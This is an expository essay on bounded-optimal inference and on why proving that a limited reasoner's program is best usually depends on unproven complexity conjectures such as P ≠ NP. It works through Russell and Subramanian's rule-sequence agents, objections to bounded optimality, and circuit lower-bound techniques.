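# Bounded-Optimal Inference and Whether Computational Limits Can Be Proved Without Unproven Conjectures

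## Why an ideal reasoner cannot be run, and what computational limits are

Bounded-optimal inference is reasoning by a program that, roughly, scores at least as well as any other program the same machine could run in the same environment. The notion belongs to artificial intelligence and decision theory, where the older standard of rationality describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think, which nobody can build. To prove that a program is bounded-optimal, one has to show that no other program the machine could run does better. For most interesting tasks, mathematicians can so far do that only by assuming an unproved conjecture, the best known being P ≠ NP.

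A bet on a distant digit of π illustrates most of the problem. Suppose a ticket costs 20 cents and pays a dollar if the digit in decimal place number 10^100 is a 7. The digit is not random, because it follows from the definition of π, which the person offered the ticket knows. But no one can compute it. The record in June 2026 was 314 trillion digits, which took nearly 110 days on a single server according to Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026), and place 10^100 is more than 10^85 times further out. A sensible person gives each of the ten digits probability 1/10, values the ticket at ten cents and doesn't buy it.

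### The ideal and what it assumes

The standard theory of rational choice, expected-utility maximisation, cannot reproduce that sensible judgement. A reasoner following it lists the possible consequences x₁, x₂, … of each option, gives each one a probability pᵢ and a utility u(xᵢ), and takes the option with the largest sum Σ pᵢ·u(xᵢ). The buyer's ten cents is one such sum, 1/10 × $1 + 9/10 × $0. The probabilities come from Bayesian updating. The reasoner starts with a probability for every hypothesis, multiplies it after each observation by the probability the hypothesis gave to that observation, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

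A perfect Bayesian cannot assign probability 1/10 to the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7. Probability theory requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies this law to π. If the digit is in fact a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, since any statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. It can assign the claim only probability 0 or 1, and to know which is right it must already know the digit. Philosophers use the term "logical omniscience" for this assumption that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what it knows.

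In 1967, Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the subjective theory of probability, observed that a person made to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute that digit to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. He wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking, and suspected, but could not show, that the attempt would lead to paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reprints the passage.

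The buyer of the ticket has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows but that one has not had time to work out. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer whose program we know and whose output we have to guess. If the output depends on a coin toss we did not see, we have to look at the coin, because more thought will not help. More thought would help if the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, since there is nothing left to observe. Bayes' theorem is useful for the coin toss but does not tell us how to reason about the digit.

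*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives a version of the bet with a second option. An agent chooses between the value of the 10^100th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and a certain 0.6. If the agent cannot predict the digit better than a coin toss, the digit is worth 0.5 and the agent should take the 0.6. Bayesian decision theory yields only the instruction to calculate the digit and then choose, which does not help an agent that cannot do the calculation.

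The ideal in its full form cannot be kept even as a limit that faster and faster machines approach. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of a perfect learning agent, weighs every computable environment, giving more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points out that AIXI itself is not computable, although every environment it considers is. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that the same problem arises in arithmetic alone. If a reasoner must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, no formula of arithmetic can define its probabilities, let alone a program compute them. Such a formula would amount to a definition of arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved arithmetic cannot contain. The paper then considers a weaker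 requirement, that the probabilities respect whatever the usual axioms can prove. No probabilities that meet this requirement are computable outright, but some are computable in the limit, meaning that a program can print a stream of guesses that eventually settles on the right value, with no sign at any stage of how close it has come.

More time would not fix that. The digit of π is different because a known program would eventually print it. Bounded optimality mainly deals with this shortage of time on questions that a program could in principle answer. Herbert Simon's earlier proposal, satisficing, replaces the search for the best option with a search that stops at the first option above a preset threshold. Another earlier proposal, I. J. Good's "type II" rationality, still maximises but includes a penalty for the time and effort spent thinking.

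### What "no time to compute it" means

Aaronson (2011) argued that how efficiently a machine can compute something is a philosophical question as well as a practical one, and used logical omniscience as one example. Computational complexity theory makes the question exact, starting by counting a program's steps as a function of the length of its input in symbols. The number 10^100 takes only 101 digits to write, so a program that needs 10^100 steps to reach the 10^100th digit of π is extremely slow for an input that fits on two lines.

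A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* contrasts two ancient procedures. Euclid's algorithm, which checks whether two numbers share a factor, runs in polynomial time. It needs at most about five divisions for each digit of the smaller number, or about 2,000 for 400-digit numbers. Trial division, which looks for a factor of a single number by trying candidates one after another, takes exponential time. For a 400-digit number, it may have to try nearly 10^200 candidates, even if it stops at the square root.

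P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time program answers correctly on every input. For example, deciding whether two numbers share a factor greater than 1 is in P. Polynomial time is a crude standard for efficiency, since a running time of n^100 is polynomial but impractical. It is convenient, though, because a polynomial-time program can call another and the combined program still runs in polynomial time.

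NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed list means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer can do quickly, but nobody knows a method of finding such a list that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. The general problem, in which the size of the group is part of the input, is called the clique problem. P ≠ NP is the still-open conjecture that some problems in NP cannot be solved by any polynomial-time program.

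Thousands of problems in NP stand or fall together, and the tool that ties them to each other is the reduction: a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves the answer. Take the problem of making a logical formula true when the formula is a string of clauses, each a choice among three possibilities, such as

(p or q or r) and (not-p or q or not-r) and (p or not-q or not-r).

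We draw a triangle for each clause and label its corners with the clause's three possibilities. We then draw a line between any two corners in different triangles that contradict each other, such as p and not-p. Suppose we can find three corners with no line between any two of them. They must come from different triangles, since the corners of a triangle are joined, and none of them contradict each other. They can therefore all be true together, which makes every clause true. In this example, we can choose p from the first triangle, q from the second and p from the third, and setting p and q to true satisfies the formula. Conversely, any way of making the formula true gives such a set. If we now join every unjoined pair of corners and separate every joined pair, the set becomes a clique, in which every corner is joined to every other. A fast program for finding cliques would therefore give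 a fast program for deciding whether formulas of this kind can be satisfied.

A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that deciding whether a Boolean formula can be made true is NP-hard, and the translation just described shows that the clique problem is too. Finding the shortest tour through a list of cities is also NP-hard, so NP-hardness matters to anyone designing a machine that plans.

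All of this concerns the worst case. A program's worst-case running time is the longest it takes on any input of a given length, so a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy on nearly all inputs. Average-case hardness means hardness on typical inputs drawn from some distribution. In factoring, for example, a program that tries only the number 2 finds a factor of a random large number half the time, because half of all whole numbers are even. Yet no efficient method is known for factoring the product of two large primes of similar size on an ordinary computer. Worst-case hardness often doesn't matter for a reasoner judged by its average score in an environment, because the hard inputs might never occur there.

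A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on average, meaning that no efficient program can invert it on more than a negligible share of random inputs. The standard candidate is multiplication of two large random primes, which is quick to do but can be inverted only by factoring the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP. An input that produces a given output is a short answer that can be checked quickly, so if P equalled NP, an efficient program could find it.

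A pseudorandom sequence comes from a fixed procedure, but no efficient program can predict it better than it could predict coin tosses. Cryptographers can build generators of such sequences from any one-way function. A generator might stretch a secret string of 256 random bits into a million bits. A logically omniscient reasoner could predict the sequence almost from the start, since after a few hundred bits very few of the 2^256 possible secrets would still fit. A reasoner with a real computer should bet on the next bit at even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly treat the digits of π as pseudorandom relative to an agent's computational resources.

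### Why limits are harder to prove than abilities

To prove an upper bound on a problem, one writes down a program and shows that it solves the problem within a certain number of steps. A lower bound is a proof that every program of a stated kind needs at least a certain number of steps, so it has to cover programs nobody has thought of. Fortnow remarks that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among much else, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves the clique problem.

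Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers illustrates both upper and lower bounds. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. In October 2026, OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, which is an upper bound. In November, according to Computational Complexity, OpenAI proved a matching lower bound by showing that any calculation that uses only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions. This result doesn't cover programs that work on the individual bits of the numbers, and no one has proved that such programs can't do better.

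Lower bounds against all programs do exist, and the oldest technique for proving them is short. It can be applied to the question of whether a program whose text has length n, when run on its own text, answers "yes" within 2^n steps. Suppose a polynomial-time program D always answered this question correctly. We could then build a program C that runs D on whatever text it receives and gives the opposite answer. C also runs in polynomial time, so if we pad its text with enough idle instructions, it finishes on its own text in fewer than 2^n steps. If C answers "yes" on its own text, then D answered "no" about C, which is wrong because C did answer "yes" in time. If C answers "no", then D answered "yes", which is also wrong. Hence D cannot exist. The argument rules out every polynomial-time program at once, but only because the question is about programs and their running times. Nobody has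 found a comparably strong argument for the clique problem.

The two theorems that result look much alike:

- No polynomial-time program can decide, for every program text of length n, whether that program answers "yes" on its own text within 2^n steps.
- If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time program can decide, for every network and every number k, whether the network contains k mutual friends.

The first result is unconditional because it rests on no unproved statement about hardness, while the second is conditional because its premise is a hardness assumption. Conditional results are also much easier to prove. Their proofs consist of reductions, which are programs, so the mathematician has to write a program instead of ruling out every program. This largely explains why conditional results about natural problems are so common and unconditional ones so rare.

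The right choice in the bet on π also depends on an unproven assumption. Taking the certain 0.6 is right only if the agent cannot do better than chance on the digit, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that, as far as they know, nobody has established whether one can guess the nth digit better than chance in fewer than about n steps. The claim also cannot be about one fixed digit, because some tiny program always makes the right choice there. It simply takes the digit or takes the 0.6, whichever pays more, and no lower bound can rule it out. They therefore judge an agent on an endless sequence of bets. In their main example, round t offers the digit in binary place 2^t against a certain sum that varies from round to round, and a good agent learns to take the digit when the sum is below one half and the sum when it is above. If those digits are pseudorandom, no efficient agent can do better.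 That assumption is very believable but unproven. Can one say, and prove, that a limited reasoner does as well as possible without assuming that some task is hard?

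## Specifying the best program for a given machine

For some very simple machines, a program can be proved to be the best. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian defined bounded optimality exactly and constructed programs that provably have it, without assuming that any task is hard. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz had used the term in 1987 for making the best use of limited reasoning resources. But a proof that a program is the best requires an exact definition of which programs are being compared, what machine they run on and how they are scored.

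### Agents, machines and programs

The first definitions describe an agent's behaviour without considering how it is computed. At each tick of a clock, the agent receives a percept (its sensor readings) and responds with an action, which may be to do nothing. Its agent function f maps every possible history of percepts to the next action. An environment E has a state that changes with the agent's actions and determines the next percept. Together, f and E produce a history of states, and a utility function U assigns that history a score, the value V(f, E). A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will meet can assign each one a probability and average the values using those probabilities. Russell and Subramanian use "task environment" for the environment, or the distribution over environments, together with the utility function.

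Computing enters with the architecture M, which is the machine. At each tick, M takes a program l, the contents of the program's memory and the latest percept, carries out as many instructions as fit into the tick, and returns new memory contents and an action. A program that is still thinking when the tick ends may produce no action, and the world moves on in the meantime. Running l on M therefore produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), with all the delays included. The functions that programs can produce in this way form the feasible set:

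Feasible(M) = {f : f = Agent(l, M) for some program l that M can run}

A function is feasible only if some program gives the right output on this machine at the right tick. This is a stricter condition than computability, which requires only that some program eventually gives the right output.

The value of a program is the value of the behaviour it produces, so V(l, M, E) = V(Agent(l, M), E). The ideal of the classical theory and the new standard then differ only in what one is allowed to vary:

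- Perfectly rational: f_opt = argmax V(f, E), over all agent functions f.
- Bounded-optimal: l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run.

"Argmax" stands for whichever choice makes the quantity after it largest. If several programs tie for the highest value, each of them is bounded-optimal.

Russell and Subramanian use tournament chess on a personal computer as an illustration. The perfectly rational agent function always plays to maximise its expected points, and they claim that no program can do this. Almost everyone would agree, but nobody has proved it for every program that fits on the computer. The definition of l_opt doesn't depend on this claim. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has 2^26 bits, about 67 million, so there are 2^(2^26) possible programs, a number with about 20 million digits. At least one of them must have the best expected score against the assumed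 opponents, because a finite list of scores always has a highest entry.

Russell (2017) recalls in *Defining Intelligence* that he wanted a definition of intelligence that would necessarily have a solution. Bounded optimality meets this requirement, so proving that a bounded-optimal program exists takes no conjecture. Proving that a particular program is bounded-optimal is a separate problem, and Russell and Subramanian remark drily that they are not yet ready to announce the best chess program for an eight-megabyte PC.

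### Why programs and not actions

Russell and Subramanian chose to optimise programs after rejecting three alternatives. They rejected perfect rationality because choosing takes time. Calculative rationality, which they regard as the standard AI research had used until then, requires only that the agent eventually return the action that would have been right when it began deliberating. A chess program that searches the whole game tree meets this standard, but it may take 10^50 times too long and will lose on the clock.

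Metalevel rationality, which Good called "type II" rationality, requires an agent to find the best combination of a course of deliberation and the resulting action for each decision. In chess with a time limit per move, the agent would examine exactly those continuations that lead to the best move it could find within the limit. But selecting those continuations is itself a computation, often a harder one than choosing the move. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes the regress that follows. If P is the original problem and F(P) is the problem of solving P while accounting for the computation used in thinking, then thinking about F(P) also uses computation, so the agent should be solving F(F(P)), and so on. In practice, researchers stop after one step and hope that it is good enough.

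Bounded optimality ends the regress because the agent only runs its program and does not have to do the optimisation itself. The program may sometimes think for too long or make a poor move, but it is still bounded-optimal if no other program on that machine does better overall. Russell and Subramanian compare this with the shift in moral philosophy from judging single acts to judging general rules for acting. Russell later made the point more strongly, arguing that the idea of a "rational action" makes no sense for a bounded system and that one can only ask how to configure the system to do best on average.

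With unlimited computation, the difference would hardly matter, since the best policy is the one that takes the best action in every state. With limited computation, the two can differ, as a puzzle about a scrambled string shows. Suppose a function turns every 512-bit string into a different 512-bit string, and is easy to compute but hard to undo. Someone picks a string at random and shows us only the scrambled version. We have to guess how often the letter e appears in the original when written in hexadecimal, which represents every four bits by a digit from 0 to 9 or a letter from a to f. The original has 512/4 = 128 hexadecimal digits, and each is an e with probability 1/16, so the natural guess is 8. That guess is exactly right about one time in seven. Suppose this string contains ten e's. Should a limited reasoner have answered 10?

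If the task environment consists of this one string, the program "print 10" is bounded-optimal, no matter how hard the function is to undo. As with the bet on one fixed digit of π, we cannot determine from a single case what a limited reasoner ought to answer. If the environment instead draws a fresh string each time from the 2^512 possible strings, no machine can store the answers for more than a tiny fraction of them. A program that always prints 8 is then probably close to the best. It also prints 8 for our string, which is wrong. We can call 8 the reasonable answer only because it is the output of a program that does well across the whole distribution.

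The word "probably" is needed because the claim depends on a hardness assumption. To prove that 8 is about the best one can do, we would have to assume that no efficient program can extract useful information about the number of e's from the scrambled string. Assuming that the scrambling function is one-way would not be enough, because a function can be hard to invert as a whole and still leave half of its input readable. A program could then count the e's in that half and beat the constant guess.

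### A machine with a short menu

Russell and Subramanian's recipe for a provably bounded-optimal agent has four steps:

1. Specify the environment and the utility function.
2. Specify the class of machines.
3. Propose a method of constructing programs.
4. Prove that the programs it constructs are bounded-optimal.

They carried it out for environments that consist of separate episodes. In each episode, the agent faces a new problem, chooses one final action and collects a reward that depends on the action and when it was taken. The machine has a set of ready-made decision procedures, which they call rules. Each rule is a black box described by its run time and its quality, which is the expected reward for following its recommendation. A program is a fixed sequence of rules. The machine runs them in order on the same input until the sequence ends or the deadline arrives, then follows the recommendation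 of the best rule that has finished. It receives a signal when the deadline arrives, but no earlier warning.

Their example has three rules. Rule 1 has quality 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, rule 2 has quality 0.5 and takes 5 seconds, and rule 3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment between 0 and 10 seconds. If it falls before any rule has finished, the score is zero.

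The value of a sequence is the expected quality of the best rule finished by the deadline. If rule 1 runs before rule 2, they finish after 2 and 7 seconds. The deadline falls between those times with probability 0.5, when the best finished rule has quality 0.2, and after both with probability 0.3, when the best has quality 0.5. The sequence's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

| Sequence | Rules finish at | Value |
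|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Rule 2 | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 3 | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Rule 1, then rule 2 | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Rule 1, then rule 3 | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

There are fifteen ways to order one, two or three of the rules, but the other ten add nothing. Running a worse rule after a better one is pointless because the machine would never follow the worse rule's recommendation. Rule 2 followed by rule 3 takes 12 seconds, and all three in order take 14. Rule 3 misses the deadline in either case, so both sequences score 0.25, the same as without it.

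The best value is therefore 0.25, and both rule 2 alone and rule 1 followed by rule 2 achieve it. Russell and Subramanian name the two-rule sequence as the optimal one, and it is optimal, but not uniquely so. Running rule 1 first gains 0.2 if the deadline falls in the three seconds between 2 and 5. It loses 0.3, the difference between the two rules, if the deadline falls in the two seconds between 5 and 7, because rule 2 now finishes later. The gain (3 × 0.2) and the loss (2 × 0.3) are equal, so the two programs have the same value.

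Rule 3 is the most accurate procedure available, and a designer who valued only the quality of the final answer would choose it, but it scores 0.21. If the deadline were always 8 seconds, rule 3 would score 0.7 and be the right choice. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a known deadline the best program is always a single rule, the one of highest quality that finishes in time. A single rule is also best when there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount. Sequences of rules become useful when the deadline is uncertain.

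A longer menu has too many sequences to check by hand. Forty rules have 2^40 subsets, about a trillion, even with only one order for each. Russell and Subramanian reduce the work in two stages. They first prove that some optimal sequence runs its rules in increasing order of quality. If a worse rule comes right after a better one, deleting the worse one never leaves the machine worse off, because the machine would never have used that rule's recommendation and every later rule now finishes sooner.

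They then fill in a table that gives, for each rule and finishing time, the highest value of any sequence ending with that rule at that time. Adding a rule of quality q after one of quality q′ raises the value by (q − q′) times the probability that the new rule finishes before the deadline. Adding rule 2 after rule 1 therefore gains 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, on top of the 0.16 from rule 1 alone. Since this gain depends only on the previous rule and the finishing time, the method doesn't need to track earlier rules. For n rules with a total run time of L, it takes on the order of n²L steps, or about 1.3 million for forty rules that take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 40 seconds. When the deadline follows a uniform or an exponential distribution, they found methods whose running time doesn't depend on L.

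### The mail sorter, and learning the menu

Russell and Subramanian tried the construction on a simulated mail sorter, a machine that reads handwritten postcodes and drops each letter into a bin. An episode begins when a letter arrives and must end before the next one does. A letter scores 1 in the correct bin and 0 in the wrong one. The machine can also reject a letter, which takes no time. The menu consisted of 40 neural networks with run times from 1 to 40 seconds. Russell and Subramanian assumed that a network's accuracy rises with its run time t as 1 − e^(−0.9t), which gives about 59% for the one-second network and 99% for the five-second one.

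They compared the bounded-optimal sequence with the best single network and with two rules of thumb, which pick the network that would finish before the next letter in 50% or in 90% of cases. Both the sequence and the best single network scored highest at around six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence scored about 7% more than the single network on the same hardware, mainly because it rejected fewer letters. When the intervals between letters varied more widely around the same 20-second average, the sequence's performance hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

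The 7% figure comes from the simulation and depends on the accuracy curve chosen for it, so it could be negligible with a different curve. The optimality of the sequence, however, is a theorem that holds as long as the designer is right about the run times, the qualities and the distribution of arrivals.

A designer will rarely know the rules' qualities in advance, so Russell and Subramanian also consider an agent whose rules come from a learning algorithm. The algorithm trains on sample episodes and produces one rule for each possible run time. If each rule's quality is within ε of the best possible for its run time, and the estimate of that quality is within ε_q of the true value, then the sequence built from these rules and estimates falls short of the optimum by at most ε + 2ε_q. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the shortfall is at most 0.04.

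The proof has two steps. First, replacing every rule in the ideal sequence with its learned counterpart lowers the value by at most ε, because a sequence's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules. Second, the designer may pass over this learned sequence for another with a higher estimated value. The estimate for each sequence is off by at most ε_q, so this mistake lowers the true value by at most 2ε_q. Both bounds hold only with high probability, since the sample episodes might be unrepresentative. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially as the errors shrink.

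The theorem assumes that there is a learning algorithm that comes within ε of the best rule in a given language of rules. Such algorithms exist for some languages, but the theorem does not establish whether a given language has a fast one.

### Objections to bounded optimality as a goal

Das thinks that bounded optimality is the right goal for designing agents but doubts that anyone can reach it. For any reasonably complex problem, the best program will be extremely hard to find, and even a designer who found it might be unable to prove that it was the best. Bounded optimality shifts the burden of being rational from the agent to the designer. Das still considers this an improvement, because the designer bears the burden only once, while the agent would bear it with every decision.

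Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) state this worry mathematically in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*. They study evolution as the designer of minds, but their theorem applies to any designer. The design problem consists of a list of situations, a score for each action in each situation, and a class of possible architectures with their costs. The task is to find an architecture whose average score reaches a given threshold at no more than a given cost. They prove that this is NP-hard for resource-rational architectures, which trade decision quality against computational cost. The proof is a reduction from the NP-hard problem of choosing triples from a collection so that every element appears in exactly one chosen triple.

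Designing a classically rational agent is easy by comparison. The designer only has to write a short program that tries every action in every possible situation and picks the best, though the program will take far too long to run. If the architecture has to decide quickly, its designer has to do the hard work instead.

Rich and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can reliably solve the design problem with a reasonable amount of resources. That conclusion follows from NP-hardness only if P ≠ NP, so the objection that bounded-optimal programs are too hard to find is also conditional. The result is about the worst case over a broad class of design problems, and particular problems can be easy, such as arranging forty mail-reading networks, which a computer can do in a moment.

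A common reply to the objection, which Icard (2023) states clearly in *Resource Rationality*, is that optimality is an outsider's assessment of an agent. The agent doesn't have to calculate the optimum, know that it has reached it or even aim for it, and in some situations the best advice for it is not to deliberate at all. Psychologists who use the idea take the same view. In *Computational Rationality*, Lewis, Howes and Singh (2014) explain human behaviour by specifying a limited machine, an environment and a utility function, and then working out which program would be best. In their account, the theorist does the optimising, not the person whose behaviour is being explained.

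Icard's reply answers the charge that bounded optimality demands too much of agents, and it seems sound as a defence of the concept. But it does not help anyone who has to prove that an agent's program is optimal. If the agent need not find the optimum, somebody else must find it, or at least show that the agent's program has reached it. Das's complaint was about designers, so Icard's reply does not answer it.

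The designer may also assume the wrong distribution. In the three-rule example, suppose the designer believed the deadline fell between 0 and 10 seconds, but it actually falls anywhere between 0 and 20. Rule 2 alone, which was optimal under the mistaken belief, now scores 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, while Rule 3 alone would score 0.65 × 0.7 = 0.455. The agent loses about a sixth of the achievable score even though the proof was sound. Lewis and colleagues accept that optimality is relative to an environment, and use this to explain why behaviour that looks poor in a laboratory task may be optimal for the environment to which people have adapted. Forgetting is one example, since in everyday life people become less likely to need a piece of information as time passes.

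This relativity is less welcome to an engineer because, as Das points out, a designer may not know what set of problems to expect and may have completely wrong beliefs about it. An agent with many tasks also has to share its resources among them, so the best program overall may not be the best for any single task. Das suggests testing programs on problems that are as realistic as possible and using the best known program for the job. That is sensible engineering, but it gives up the claim to optimality, because a better program may exist that nobody has found yet.

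There are also few worked examples. Das imagines an agent called Mary who sees a list of numbers, predicts whether a label will be 0 or 1, learns the answer and repeats this 100 times. She earns one point per correct prediction. The task is simple, but nobody can name the best program for her, even if we specify her computer exactly. She could use any of several standard learning methods, none of which clearly beats the others across different kinds of data. Russell and Subramanian concede that they presented only very simple agents and that strict bounded optimality is probably hard to achieve when the space of programs is larger. Partly for this reason, they proposed a looser version that ignores a constant factor in the machine's speed.

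### Why the proof needed no conjecture

Russell and Subramanian could prove their sequences optimal because they knew every competing program: the machine in their proofs runs only sequences of rules from the menu. Two numbers describe each rule, and together with the distribution of the deadline they determine the score of every sequence exactly. With three rules, we can check the sequences one by one. With forty, the argument about deleting rules and the table of best values cover all of them. The proof never has to account for programs that nobody has thought of, a requirement that makes the clique problem so difficult.

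The theorem therefore compares only fixed sequences of networks from the menu. A program that runs a two-second network first, then a slower one only if the postcode isn't clearly legible, might well beat every fixed sequence, but the theorem excludes it because the machine as specified can't run it. The theorem also doesn't show whether a better five-second network could replace the one on the menu. If the sorter's chip could run any program that fits in its memory, the designer would have to show that no such program reads handwriting better in five seconds, and knowing the run times and qualities of forty existing networks would help little with that.

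## Proving that no other program does better

Claiming that a program is the best a machine can run amounts to claiming a lower bound on the time or memory that any better program needs. Suppose a machine gets one second per round. In each round it sees a random network of people, answers whether the network contains a clique of a given size, and scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The designer has a program that is right 80% of the time. Calling that program bounded-optimal means claiming that every program that is right more often needs more than a second per round, or more memory than the machine has.

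There are far too many programs to score one by one, so the designer needs an argument that covers them all. Mathematicians know a few such arguments, but most concern how the computation a task requires grows with the length of the input, not what a particular chip can do in a second.

### More time solves more problems

The most general of these arguments proves the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. The theorem states that programs with more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot. The proof adds a time limit to the oldest technique for lower bounds, the diagonal argument, which runs a program on its own text and gives the opposite answer.

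In this example, the two time limits are n² and n³ steps. A program H receives a text of length n, treats it as a program, and runs that program on that same text for up to n³ steps. If the program finishes within the limit, H gives the opposite answer; otherwise, H answers "no". Either way, H needs about n³ steps.

Suppose that some program Q gives the same answers as H on every text but never takes more than n² steps. We feed H the text of Q. On a standard model of a computer, imitating another program multiplies the running time by about log n, so H can imitate Q's whole run in about n² log n steps. For a text of 1,000 symbols, that is about 10 million steps, and the stopwatch allows a billion. If Q's text is too short for this to work, we pad it with idle instructions. H therefore finishes and gives the opposite of Q's answer. But we assumed that Q agrees with H on every text, including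 its own, so Q cannot exist.

The argument uses no unproven conjectures, and it works for any two time limits as long as the longer one exceeds the shorter by more than the logarithmic factor. For example, some problems can be solved in n^100 steps but not in n^99.

This proof is of little use to our designer, though, because it shows only that Q is wrong about its own text. In an environment that draws texts at random, that one text among 2^n might never come up, and Q could score almost perfectly. The argument also does not extend to the clique problem. It works against Q because H has enough time to imitate Q. A problem in NP has a checker that runs in some fixed power of n, say n³, while a program that tries to solve the problem may take n^100 steps and still count as polynomial. The checker does not have time to imitate such a program and so cannot contradict it in this way.

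### Counting gates

Much of the search for stronger bounds concerns circuits. A Boolean circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes at most two bits and outputs one, and its size is the number of gates. One can turn any program that takes T steps on inputs of a given length into a circuit with roughly T log T gates for that length, so a problem that needs many gates also needs many steps. Circuits are, if anything, more powerful than programs, because their designer can use a different circuit for each input length. They also suit the study of bounded optimality, because a chip is a circuit of fixed size.

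Claude Shannon showed by counting that almost every yes-or-no function of n bits needs about 2^n/n gates. *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021) recalls this result before turning to how little is known about particular functions. We can redo the count for 20 bits. A yes-or-no function of 20 bits is a table of 2^20 = 1,048,576 answers, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Each gate in a 20,000-gate circuit performs one of 16 possible operations on two inputs, each drawn from at most 20,020 sources, so there are fewer than 2^652,000 such circuits. Nearly all functions of 20 bits therefore need more than 20,000 gates.

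The count does not identify any specific hard function, but a designer cares about particular tasks, such as reading postcodes or finding cliques. For functions that someone can describe, the known lower bounds are tiny. A circuit whose answer depends on all n input bits needs at least n − 1 gates, because each gate merges at most two signals into one. According to *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026), as of April 2026 nobody could name a function in NP known to need even 10n gates.

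The main method for general circuits was gate elimination. If we fix one input bit to 0 or 1, some gates become superfluous. For example, an AND gate with a 0 on one side always outputs 0, so we can delete it and simplify the gates it feeds. If we can choose a bit that removes at least three gates, about n times in a row, the circuit must have had at least about 3n gates.

Proving even a small lower bound on circuit size takes a lot of work. Yianni and Allahyar (2026), in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT*, prove that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a formula made of three-way clauses can be satisfied, needs a circuit of at least about 2.43n gates when the formula is written in n bits. They give weight 7 to each gate that tests whether its two inputs differ (or whether they match) and weight 4 to every other gate. They show that one can keep fixing bits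 so that the total weight, after some small credits, falls by at least 14 each time, so the weight must start at about 14n or more. A separate argument shows that at least about n gates have weight 4. Raising their weight to 7 adds another 3n, so seven times the number of gates is at least about 17n. They report that, for other functions, Li and Yang had proved a bound of 3.1n, and Mishra and Santhanam one of 4n. The 2021 paper on depth-3 circuits notes that gate elimination as then practised cannot reach even 5n.

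The mathematician Weis got past bounds of this kind in November 2026, with the help of a manuscript by OpenAI. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (Zhou, 2026) derives the result again and extends it to certain ways of encoding the satisfiability problem. For inputs of N bits, the circuits need at least on the order of N(log N)^η gates, where η is some constant above zero. This was the best general bound for an explicit function in early December 2026. It is an advance because the number of gates per input bit now has to grow without limit, though the bound on that number grows very slowly. If η were 1, a million input bits would require about 20 million gates, ignoring constant factors. A proof of P ≠ NP along these lines would have to beat N², N³ and every other fixed power of N.

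### Stronger bounds for arithmetic

Much larger bounds exist for circuits that treat numbers as indivisible and can only do arithmetic on them. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Since the late 1970s, researchers had regarded it as an easier problem to work on before P ≠ NP.

The result concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent of an n × n table. For both, we pick one entry from each row so that no two share a column, and multiply the picks. The permanent is the sum of these products over all the ways of picking, and the determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half the products. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc and the determinant is ad − bc. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that computes its determinant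 in only a few thousand operations. The best known method for the permanent takes about 2^n operations.

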